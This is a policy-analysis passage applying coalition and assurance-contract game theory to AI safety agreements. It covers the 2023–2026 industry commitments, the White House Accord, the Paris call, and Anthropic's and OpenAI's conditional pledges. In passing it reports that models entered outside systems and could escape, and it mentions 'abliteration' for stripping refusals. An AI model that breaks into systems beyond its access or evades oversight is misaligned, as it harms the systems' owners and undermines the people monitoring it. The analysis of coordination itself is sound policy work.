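The model's most doubtful assumption for AI is that all the parties are equal. Suppose three of the 20 developers are far ahead. Each developer still gives up 1 by restraining itself, but a leader's restraint gives everyone 0.4, while a smaller developer's gives everyone only 0.01. If the three leaders restrain themselves, each gains 1.2 − 1, or 0.2. If one leaves, the other two would each lose 0.2 by continuing, so they stop, and the one that left gets 0 instead of 0.2. This coalition is therefore stable, and it achieves nearly everything that restraint could. The other 17 developers would add a benefit of only 0.17 to each party and would give up 17 in total.

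A small group of leading developers could therefore do much more than the basic model suggests. But the example assumes that the smaller developers stay far behind, and they may not if the leaders slow down.

Barrett's model also assumes that each developer's restraint adds the same amount of safety. If a single careless developer could cause a catastrophe, restraint by 19 out of 20 might be worth very little. Suppose each developer gets a benefit of 2 if all 20 restrain themselves and nothing otherwise, and restraint lowers a developer's payoff by 1. Each then gains 1 as long as everyone takes part, so nobody wants to leave. This is a 20-player stag hunt. A large coalition can last and achieve a lot, but one holdout eliminates the benefit. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Barrett discusses real cases of this kind, such as the eradication of smallpox, which could not succeed until every country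 had stopped the disease.

Different AI dangers fit different versions of Barrett's model. Any one developer's agents could build the botnet that Amodei fears, so protection against it depends heavily on the least careful company. The pressure to cut testing times is closer to the original model, because every competitor that slows down relieves some of that pressure.

### Full compliance with an easy promise

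A large coalition may keep all its promises and still change very little. In the 1990s, some scholars of international law noticed that states mostly kept to their treaties even though few treaties punished breaches, and concluded that enforcement mattered less than people thought. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that states may comply because many treaties require little more than they would have done anyway. An agreement that requires bigger changes makes cheating more tempting, so it needs stronger enforcement.

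Suppose five developers each test a new model for 10 days before release. If they promise to test for 14 days and all comply, the agreement produces 20 extra days of testing. If they promise 60 days and only three comply, it produces 150. The second agreement produces more than seven times as much extra testing, even though its compliance rate is only 60 per cent.

Depth is harder to measure than compliance because nobody can observe what the developers would have done without an agreement. A company may start testing for 14 days because it expects to sign an agreement that requires it. The agreement then looks shallow when the company signs it, although it has already changed the company's behaviour.

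### Benefits for members only

One way to get more developers to accept a deeper promise is to give members a benefit that outsiders can't have, which economists call a club good. Buchanan analysed such goods in *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965).

In Barrett's model, let *m* be a benefit that only members receive and that takes no resources to provide. A developer that joins an active coalition gives up *c* and gains *b* from its own restraint plus *m*, so it joins if *b* + *m* is more than *c*. With *c* at 1 and *b* at 0.3, any *m* above 0.7 brings in all 20 developers. If *m* is 0.8, each of them gains 5.8, compared with 0.2 for each member of the original coalition of four. A deeper promise needs a larger membership benefit. If the 20 developers agree to do twice as much, which doubles both *c* and *b*, *m* must be more than 1.4 to keep them all in.

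Penalties for outsiders can also help an agreement attract many members while demanding a lot of them. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), William Nordhaus proposed that countries with strong climate policies form a club and charge tariffs on imports from countries outside it. In his simulations, coalitions without penalties achieved very little, while small tariffs could sustain a large coalition that cut emissions deeply.

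Governments could encourage AI developers to join by reserving contracts for members or letting them pass one safety test instead of several. Insurers could charge members less. Withholding safety warnings from outsiders would be a poor incentive, because a developer that doesn't hear about a flaw may be more willing to join but is more dangerous until it does.

### Four agreements

President Biden's White House arranged the earliest of the four agreements in July 2023. Companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September 2026. On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris call, which companies and governments signed.

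| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House Accord, 2026 | Paris call, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 7 American companies, then 8 more companies in September | 16 companies from several continents, later 20 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, with President Trump | 9 or 10 companies and 6 to 9 governments, depending on the published list |
| Main duties | Test models before release, share information about risks, protect model weights, develop ways to mark AI-made images and audio | Set limits on severe risk, and don't develop or deploy a model that would exceed them | Monitor models, have an internal team and an outside auditor check the monitoring, report to a board committee | Disclose risks, support outside evaluation, be able to shut models down, share warnings |
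| Wording | Firm, but mostly about models stronger than those of mid-2023 | Firm, but each company sets its own limits | Firm, but with no standard for judging the controls | Many qualifications, such as "as appropriate" |
| Deadlines | None | February 2025 for publishing a safety framework | None at first; the White House later announced dates in December and January | None |
| Notable absentees | Chinese developers, xAI | DeepSeek, Alibaba | Microsoft, Amazon, all developers outside the United States | Google, Meta, xAI, the American and Chinese governments |

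Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed all four.

The companies that signed the 2023 agreement intended it to last until regulations covered largely the same issues. Congress has not passed such a law, so the promises formally stand, although the administration that arranged them has left office. The promises required more change from some companies than from others. OpenAI and Anthropic already used outside experts to test their models and published the models' known weaknesses, so the testing promises changed little for them. The promise to develop ways of marking AI-made images and audio required more new work.

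The Seoul commitments went further. Companies agreed to decide in advance which risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those limits. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published frameworks of this kind, but many of the other signatories had not, and several missed the deadline for doing so.

The Seoul commitments were therefore both the broadest of the four agreements and, on paper, the deepest, which seems to contradict Barrett. One explanation is that each company set its own limits and could choose ones that were unlikely to constrain it. Another is that the cost seemed remote. If stopping a model would cost a company $10 billion and the company sees a 5 per cent chance of ever having to do it, the promise has an expected cost of $500 million. If the chance rises to 50 per cent, the expected cost rises to $5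 billion, and a company that signed willingly may try to get out of the commitment.

Neither of the 2026 agreements repeats the promise not to develop a model whose risks are too high. Nobody has formally withdrawn the Seoul commitments, and the Paris call lists them among the efforts that prepared the way for it. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports that the French presidency described the Paris call as the first declaration to bring together companies' commitments to a coordinated international response. This is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, unless the presidency meant that governments and companies had not previously signed the same text.

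### How much the Accord adds

The White House Accord sets out four layers of control. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, each company will monitor its models in training and use, partly to ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team will check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator will assess it independently, and an independent committee of the board will oversee both.

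Much of what the AI Responsibility Accord covers already existed. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that many developers already have internal safety teams, and that several American states have passed laws requiring transparency plans and incident reports. Illinois also requires safety audits. A company with customers in those states may have to do some of these things whether or not it signs the Accord.

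The outside audit is probably the largest addition. Developers already let outsiders test particular models, but under the Accord an auditor would assess whether the company's own controls work. OpenAI had allowed METR and Redwood Research to do something similar after the July incident, so the promise may change more at companies that had not invited such a review. How much it changes will depend on the auditor, and Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the document does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method. The Accord also contains no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*.

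The clause about hacking would be very demanding if the companies took it literally, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had both entered outside systems only months earlier and neither company could credibly guarantee that it would never happen again. But the companies promised controls intended to prevent it, so a company whose model escapes can still argue that it had them in place.

On 3 December, the White House announced dates that made the Accord somewhat more demanding. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. They also committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then. Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but will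 find it harder to judge the standards, which each company can apparently write for itself.

Zuckerberg told reporters that the Accord was "a start" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*), which is a fair description of its audit promise. The Accord does not limit how fast developers train more capable models, and Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

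### How much the Paris call adds

The Paris call, published as Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), covers more subjects than the Accord but qualifies more of its promises. Developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also commit to supporting independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already refuses outside evaluators could continue to do so and claim to be keeping this promise.

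How much a developer promises also depends on the verb. Developers "commit" to disclosure, but they only "acknowledge" the danger that people will remove a model's safeguards. Signatories "recognize the value" of improving incident reports and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", so they could explore the idea and drop it without breaking their promise.

In a promise that sounds much stronger, the signatories commit to complying strictly with rigorous safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, under those authorities' oversight. Companies must already obey such standards where they are law, and have nothing to comply with where none exist, so the promise adds most in countries whose authorities recognise a standard without making it compulsory.

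The Paris call's clearest new commitment is to build ways of shutting models down, including during training and internal use. This addresses a weakness, because the most serious incidents of 2026 involved models that companies were still testing or training. Like *Pacing the Frontier*, the call supports building the means to stop but doesn't commit companies to stopping, and it doesn't specify when they must use the shutdown mechanism.

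Signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. That could make it much easier to compare companies, but anyone can use the repository, including developers that haven't joined.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the call lacked enforcement power. The article also notes that the signatories set no shared limits on risk. Both criticisms are correct, but the lack of shared limits is the bigger gap, because even a regulator with strong powers could do little to enforce a call that doesn't define how much risk is too much.

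Governments have published different versions of the Paris call. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups. The version on Government.nl adds the governments of Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but leaves out the civil society groups and one company, Sakana AI of Japan. The call is open to new signatories, which would explain the added governments but not the missing company. The wording also differs. In a passage about where the participants want immediate results, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version include the word "verification", but the Canadian version does not.

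Even the longer list is short compared with that of an earlier, more general declaration on AI. In February 2025, 58 countries, including China, signed that declaration in Paris, according to a list from Canada's Prime Minister's Office (2025). The United States and the United Kingdom did not. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* reported that the British government cited "national interest." The number of governments fell from 58 to nine at most as the promises became more specific. This looks like the trade-off Barrett described, although most of the 58 governments had probably not yet had to decide whether to sign, since only about 50 people took part in the 2026 meeting.

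### Developers outside the agreement

If an agreement doesn't include every developer, restraint by its members can help outsiders catch up if customers, investors and researchers move to them. Economists studying climate policy call this leakage, because factories can escape one country's emission limits by moving to another.

If a third of the safety benefit in Barrett's example leaks away, the effective value of *b* falls from 0.3 to 0.2, and the original four members would each lose 0.2. Five members would only break even, so a stable coalition needs six. The calculation holds leakage fixed, but in practice it would shrink as more developers joined.

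Slowing down at the frontier can also slow outsiders, because they have less to copy when the leaders publish less and release fewer new models. Leakage is therefore likely to be worst when outsiders are close behind and can make progress without the leaders' discoveries.

Google and Meta signed the Accord at the White House but not the Paris call, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had publicly supported slowing down in September. Their absence from the Paris call is therefore poor evidence that they reject outside evaluation or incident reporting. The Accord's six members have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which Crowell & Moring thinks may raise antitrust concerns. Microsoft, which signed only the Paris call, could have to follow standards it had no part in writing.

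Once a company has published the parameters of an open-weight model, any promise it makes later can cover its next model but has little effect on copies that other people already have. The shutdown promise in the Paris call applies only to operations within a developer's control, which excludes those copies.

Some open-weight developers did sign, including Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs, as did Hugging Face, which distributes many such models. They accepted a clause that acknowledges the danger of "abliteration", a method of removing a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, but also supports preserving the benefits of open-weight development. That wording probably helped persuade them to sign, and it leaves open whether any model is too dangerous to publish. An agreement could answer that question by requiring tests of a model with its safeguards removed before anyone releases its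 parameters. Such a rule would commit developers to more, and the agreement might lose some of these signatories.

### China and a club of democracies

No Chinese company signed either of the 2026 agreements, but some have signed other safety commitments. Zhipu AI was one of the original signatories at Seoul, and two other Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined later. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed commitments drawn up by an industry association in China. Some of those commitments, such as testing models for dangerous weaknesses, also appear in the Western ones.

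The case for starting with democracies is partly practical, because their governments already share intelligence and have allied legal systems, and their companies can more easily accept inspectors from one another's countries. Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposes a more ambitious version, in which a coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead, partly by denying its rivals advanced chips, and would then offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported its strategy. In club theory's terms, the benefits are *m* and the denial of chips is a penalty for outsiders.

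Chinese state media have attacked this approach. The state newspaper China Daily called the plan in Amodei's September essay a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, and said a safety framework without China would not really be global. State media also presented the call to slow down as a reaction to Chinese competition, and pointed to Amodei's stated wish to slow China's progress and widen the American lead.

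The newspaper's criticism of the incentives is sound, although a state newspaper has obvious reasons to criticise an American plan. A penalty encourages an outsider to join only if joining ends the penalty. If the purpose of denying China chips is to keep it behind, Chinese developers can't end the denial by testing their models more carefully. The race model of Roussel and colleagues supports this concern, since the state that is behind may race precisely because the leader has paused.

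Amodei's defenders can answer that the lead makes slowing down possible. American companies with a two-year lead could spend a year on safety and remain ahead, while companies with a two-month lead could not. This is a reasonable argument for a temporary slowdown, but it doesn't show how the arrangement would become an agreement with China, which would have to accept permanent second place or believe that the terms would later change.

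Excluding China would matter less for some promises than for others. American and European companies can audit their own controls without China's help, and would benefit from doing so even if no Chinese company did the same. A limit on the speed of training is much harder to keep without China, because the companies keeping it are at a greater disadvantage with every month that an outsider gains.

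### Starting small

The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, is the best-known precedent for starting with a small group. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed it and agreed to cut their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and aerosol cans, by about half. Every member of the United Nations has since joined. Members agreed to larger cuts as more countries joined, and by 1996 developed countries had to stop producing CFCs almost entirely.

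The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs between members and non-members. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Barrett argued that this changed the incentives to join. When few countries belonged, a country lost little trade by staying out. Once most of its trading partners had joined, it would lose its suppliers and customers, and the threat worked because the country could avoid that loss by joining too.

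The founders wrote the first rules without China and India, which objected that the terms would make poor countries pay for a problem that rich ones had caused. To bring them in, the members changed the terms in 1990 and set up a fund to cover poorer countries' extra costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

The CFC precedent applies only partly to AI. Chemical companies were developing substitutes for CFCs, so countries could stop using CFCs and still have refrigerators. A developer that agrees not to train a more capable model has no comparable substitute to sell. CFCs were also made in factories that governments could identify, whereas a software company can hide much of its work.

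A founding group of AI developers could still borrow from the protocol's design. It would need to include enough of the leading companies for their restraint to make a real difference, as in the example with three leaders. It could publish conditions that any developer, including a Chinese one, could meet, and give each new member a benefit as soon as it met them. Access to advanced chips is the most obvious benefit, because developers everywhere want them and few companies make them. But the American government would have to agree to treat access as a reward for safe conduct, and it has mainly used its export controls to preserve an American lead.

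## Promises that depend on what others do

A developer may support every term of an agreement but not want to sign first, because if nobody follows, it will have slowed down alone. An assurance contract removes that risk by binding each signatory only once enough others have signed. Crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter work this way, charging backers only if pledges reach a project's target by a set date.

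### The parts of the contract

Many treaties are assurance contracts too. The Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997, had most of the parts that AI developers would need.

| Part | Kyoto Protocol | A version for AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 55 countries, including developed countries that produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide in 1990 | A set number of companies, including those with the most capable models |
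| Deadline | None | A date after which signatures lapse |
| What each party owes | Emission targets, listed country by country | A list of training and tests to defer, like the biologists' list of 1974 |
| Who declares the threshold met | The UN secretary-general, who receives the ratifications | A body that no signatory controls |

The threshold gave some countries much more power than others. The United States, which produced about 36 per cent of the developed countries' emissions, refused to ratify. The rest could reach 55 per cent only with Russia, which produced about 17 per cent. Before ratifying, Russia won European support for its entry into the World Trade Organization. A contract that needs a particular developer's signature would give that developer the same bargaining power.

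The Kyoto Protocol took more than seven years to come into force. AI developers couldn't wait that long if Amodei is right that a far more dangerous swarm of agents is 6 to 12 months away. With a deadline, early signatories would also know when they could stop waiting and try something else.

### What happens in experiments

Economists call the target a provision point and have tested such contracts with small sums. In *Organizing Groups for Collective Action* (1986), Robyn Dawes and colleagues gave seven strangers $5 each and let them decide privately whether to contribute it. If enough contributed, everyone received $10, including those who had kept their $5.

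A player might refuse to contribute because she fears losing her $5 if too few others contribute, or because she hopes to keep it and still collect the $10. One version of the game removed the fear by refunding contributors if the group fell short. Another removed the gain from refusing by making everyone pay if the group succeeded. Dawes and colleagues ran the experiment twice.

| Rule | Contributed, first experiment | Contributed, second experiment |
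|---|---|---|
| No refund | 51% | 64% |
| Refund if the group falls short | 61% | 65% |
| Everyone pays if the group succeeds | 86% | 93% |

The refund that an assurance contract offers made little difference. Players who expected it to encourage others to contribute had more reason not to contribute themselves.

Groups do better with practice. Mark Bagnoli and Michael McKee (1991) had groups of five play repeatedly with a refund, and they reached the target in more than four-fifths of the rounds. The players also knew how much the good was worth to one another, which rival developers don't know. Students playing for a few dollars are a poor guide to how companies will behave, but both may fear contributing alone or be tempted to let others contribute for them. An assurance contract helps a developer that is afraid of slowing down alone, but it does much less about one that hopes its rivals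 will slow down without it.

### Paying people to sign

Another weakness of the ordinary contract is that developers who expect it to fail have no reason to sign, so it fails if they all expect it to. The economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a remedy in *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts* (1998), in which the organiser promises to pay everyone who signs if the contract doesn't reach its threshold.

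Suppose five people would each get $30 of benefit from something that costs $100. The contract charges each of them $20 if all five sign. The table shows what one person gains, with and without a $5 payment if the contract fails.

| What the other four do | Decline | Sign, no payment | Sign, $5 payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four sign | $0 | $10 | $10 |
| At least one declines | $0 | $0 | $5 |

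Without the payment, signing is no better than declining if anyone else declines. The payment makes signing the better choice whatever the others do (a dominant choice, in game theory), so all five sign and the organiser never has to pay.

This depends on every signature being necessary. If four signatures were enough, at $25 each, a fifth person could decline and get the $30 benefit without paying. The payment would still ensure four signatures, but not five.

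Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas tested payments of this kind in *Early Refund Bonuses Increase Successful Crowdfunding* (2021). They found that the payments could raise the success rate of campaigns by half or more, and that paying only early contributors worked as well as paying all contributors.

For AI, a government or foundation could offer the money, but only an enormous sum would interest companies this large. The organiser also needs to know roughly what each party wants. Mark Zuckerberg has already rejected a coordinated slowdown, so a contract that required Meta's signature would probably fail and leave the organiser paying everyone else.

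### Five developers and one departure

Developers differ in how many others must keep a limit on training before they will keep it too. Suppose there are five developers, A to E. None will keep the limit alone, but A and B will each keep it if at least one other developer does, C if at least two others do, D if at least three do and E if all four do.

An organiser could ask each developer to sign with its own condition, the number of others that must also be bound. To determine whom the contract binds, she starts with all the signatories, removes any whose condition isn't met, and repeats the check on the rest until nobody else drops out. Here the four others are enough to meet each developer's condition, so the contract binds all five.

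Now one of them leaves. If it is C, the remaining four each have only three others, so E drops out. A, B and D then have two others each, which isn't enough for D. That leaves A and B, whose conditions are still met. The result depends heavily on who leaves first.

| First to leave | Who follows | Who still keeps the limit |
|---|---|---|
| E | Nobody | A, B, C and D |
| D | E | A, B and C |
| C | E, then D | A and B |
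| B | E, D, C, then A | Nobody |
| A | E, D, C, then B | Nobody |

The agreement depends on the developers that ask for least, because they would stay even if the more cautious ones left. E's departure would change nothing for the others, although E seemed the hardest to please.

But E may also notice that if it leaves, its four rivals will go on restraining themselves, and it can benefit from that. The others can make leaving much less attractive by each keeping to the limit only if four partners do, so that any departure ends the limit for everyone. But then one company's bankruptcy, or a false rumour that it has cheated, would also end the agreement.

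A notice period would help. Countries leaving the Kyoto Protocol had to give a year's notice. Developers might agree to keep their limit for 30 days after one of them announces that it is leaving, and use the time to find out why. The departing developer might gain a 30-day head start, but that may do less harm than losing the agreement over a misunderstanding.

### Conditions on capability and conditions on rivals

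AI companies have mostly written their conditional promises separately, in their own safety policies. Many of these promises require a company to have a certain safeguard if its model can do a certain dangerous thing. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability could open new routes to severe harm, and needs sufficient safeguards during development too. A company can apply these conditions by testing its own models, without knowing what its competitors are doing.

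Other conditions depend on what rivals do, and they can cancel a promise of the first type. OpenAI's 2025 framework contains both types. It says OpenAI might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly admit that it was making an adjustment, check that this didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

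OpenAI has since changed its emphasis, extending its precautions to an earlier stage of development. In September 2026, Altman said that frameworks of this kind had served their purpose but were mainly about releasing finished models, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that the work is safe, before reinforcement learning runs that it expects to make a model much more capable. The change doesn't settle what OpenAI would do if a rival skipped these precautions.

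OpenAI made its oldest promise about rivals in its 2018 charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did, the company would stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI would decide for itself whether a project qualified. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

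OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) still referred to that clause, but the company's more recent statements are hard to reconcile with it. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) contrasted a future in which a few companies control superintelligence with one in which power is spread among people. In November 2026 the company said it didn't want a race with a single winner. Putting its staff and computers behind the leading project would make a single winner more likely.

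Anthropic moved in the opposite direction, from a promise that applied almost regardless of rivals to one that depends on what they do. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. Under an exception in the policy by 2024, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent ones, but it would acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

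In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense while competitors were racing ahead.

By June, Anthropic was calling for a worldwide way to slow or pause AI development. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic made this conditional on the leading developers taking part and having a credible way to show that they had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine he didn't think this was a genuine call to slow down.

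### Do such clauses excuse everyone?

Critics think a promise is worthless if it depends on what rivals do. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* cites OpenAI's 2025 clause as evidence that no company wants to slow down first, even if they all agree that a slowdown would be safer. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software engineer's post on the blog Tech Trenches, makes the same complaint about Anthropic's June position, calling it "a pledge that never has to be kept" because one rival will always refuse.

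A conditional promise is less reliable when a single rival can release everyone from it. Suppose a developer has four rivals, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of relaxing its safeguards in a given year. The chance that at least one does is about 34 per cent. If the developer were released from its promise only when two or more rivals had relaxed their safeguards, the chance of release would fall to about 5 per cent.

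Anthropic's February condition has a different problem. At most one developer can have a significant lead over all the others. If every company adopted the same condition, no more than one would ever have to pause, and in a close race none would.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 without a treaty, and the Soviet government later said it wouldn't resume unless the Western powers did. France, which hadn't joined, tested its first bomb in 1960. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, it cited the French tests among its reasons.

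The argument for these clauses is that unconditional promises weren't believable. Anthropic made something close to one and gave it up within two and a half years, when its rivals were close and the promise might soon have become hard to keep. A promise that everyone expects a company to break gives its rivals no reason to hold back. A conditional promise can give them a reason if they believe it, because they then know that if they cut corners, others will follow and take away their advantage. In the repeated game described earlier, this threat makes cooperation worthwhile.

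Developers have good reason to make safety promises conditional on what rivals do, but they should not judge for themselves whether the conditions have been met. A developer under pressure will find it easy to believe that a rival has been careless. OpenAI's duty to announce any adjustment to its safeguards was a useful check, because critics could then ask for its evidence. A stronger clause would name the event that triggers it, let an outsider decide whether that event had happened, and allow the company to relax only the relevant safeguard, and only for a fixed time.

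### Amodei's September plan

When Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026, he divided his proposals according to how much they depended on other people. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show researchers much about how advanced systems might deceive or manipulate people. Amodei now believed that even one or two extra years, spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

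1. Each frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, who look at how it trains its models as well as at the finished ones.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree common safety standards and limits on how fast unchecked progress can go, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

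Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone, and asked governments to require the same of other companies. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out that this step lets outsiders see what Anthropic does but doesn't slow it down. All the proposals for slowing down depended on others.

The third step has four levels, and the hardest is a full pause. The other three are agreements to ban obviously dangerous uses, to test systems before release, and to set a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems). Infobae reports that Amodei thought the speed limit was only just possible and compared it to the SALT agreements, which limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles from 1972.

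The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects to that comparison. Satellites could count missiles, but a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Amodei recognises that verification is difficult, which is partly why his plan puts the evaluators first, but evaluators at Anthropic can't tell Americans what a Chinese company is doing.

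Neither the US nor the Chinese government was eager for an agreement. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, notes that Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington must be ready to threaten severe trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. Such a threat might change China's incentives, but it would also make Chinese leaders more suspicious of the terms.

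### The November essay and what Anthropic did alone

By November, Amodei wanted a law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* sets out five principles for American legislation, and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the details:

- Companies must assess the risks when they start training a frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as before release.
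- A government agency or a licensed third party tests and audits models, and the authorities can block training or use that poses an unacceptable risk.
- Companies must admit embedded evaluators.
- Companies must wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and the authorities can extend the wait.
- The authorities can stop training or deployment if a model's safeguards don't match its capabilities.

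A law of this kind binds every developer in the United States at once, so a developer's promise no longer has to depend on what its American rivals do. The waiting period turns the speed limit into a rule that a company could follow. It gives human researchers time to study a new model before that model helps build another.

Suppose a developer takes 120 days to build each generation and needs the previous one's help to start. It could complete about six generations in two years. A 90-day wait between generations would reduce that to between three and four. The wait matters even more if AI makes building faster. With a build time of 10 days, the developer could complete 73 generations in two years without a wait, but only about seven with one. However fast building becomes, a 90-day wait allows at most about four generations a year.

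This calculation assumes that everyone can tell when a new generation has arrived. A developer might instead make many small improvements, none large enough to trigger the wait. Older models could also keep doing research during the wait. The law would need a measure of capability that detects gradual gains.

Anthropic began a 14-day version on its own. For two weeks after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make later models more capable, though it may use it for security and safety work. A 14-day wait would still allow up to 26 generations a year, so Anthropic will learn how to run such a rule but won't slow down much.

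The delay to pretraining is a bigger sacrifice. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic postponed the start from November to January 2027 and will postpone it again if its security and alignment haven't improved enough. Smaller research continues in the meantime. Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than 100 others. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that Anthropic has dealt with over 18,000 internal security weaknesses. Amodei described these as first steps that he hoped to formalise over time.

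Tech Trenches asks how an outsider could know that Anthropic delayed anything. Nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and Anthropic decides when its own security is good enough. The post concedes that there probably was a delay, because Anthropic had already told investors in its October share prospectus that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. That makes the delay believable, but rivals still can't tell how much progress Anthropic gave up.

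### What the rivals offered

Altman made a matching promise on evaluators, but the other first replies to the September essay offered little. Musk wrote only "Dario is right", and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that this set out no policy.

Two days later Altman went further. According to The Free Press Journal, he said companies didn't need to wait for legislation or permission from competition authorities to start earning public confidence, and that no amount of American competitive pressure could justify recklessness. He also said pacing meant accepting slower progress than might otherwise be possible, but not stopping. This was closer to an unconditional promise than OpenAI's 2025 clause, although he gave no figure for the slowdown.

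OpenAI's position on 30 November, set out in *People must remain in control of the future*, put more weight on what others do. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, complained of making safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". They said OpenAI had lost ground because of the September pause. They proposed limits on how far superintelligence could exceed human intelligence. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved, but developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold.

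To measure progress towards a threshold, OpenAI suggested using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the correct *i*th token (a word or part of a word) in a text of *N* tokens, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. If that probability rises to 1/2, perplexity falls to 2, so lower is better. OpenAI said it would publish its own figures even though competitors could learn from them.

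This has serious gaps as a common measure. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Jakub Pachocki, the OpenAI chief scientist who proposed it, admitted that it is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code. OpenAI also didn't say where the first limit should be, who would verify it or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

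Amodei welcomed the measure. The two companies still disagree about who should decide, since OpenAI wants developers to agree on standards and Anthropic wants a law. Altman and Brockman did make one promise that doesn't mention rivals. They said they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and asked every other developer to promise the same. But a company can continue developing its models without breaking that promise as long as it believes they remain under control.

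### Small steps that a rival can match

Rivals that can't agree on a whole plan can still match each other's concessions one step at a time. The psychologist Charles Osgood described this approach in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), written about the Cold War. One side announces a small concession, invites the other to respond, and carries it out on schedule whether or not the other does. If the other side does something similar, the first takes a larger step. Each step must be small enough that it wouldn't be disastrous if the other side ignored it.

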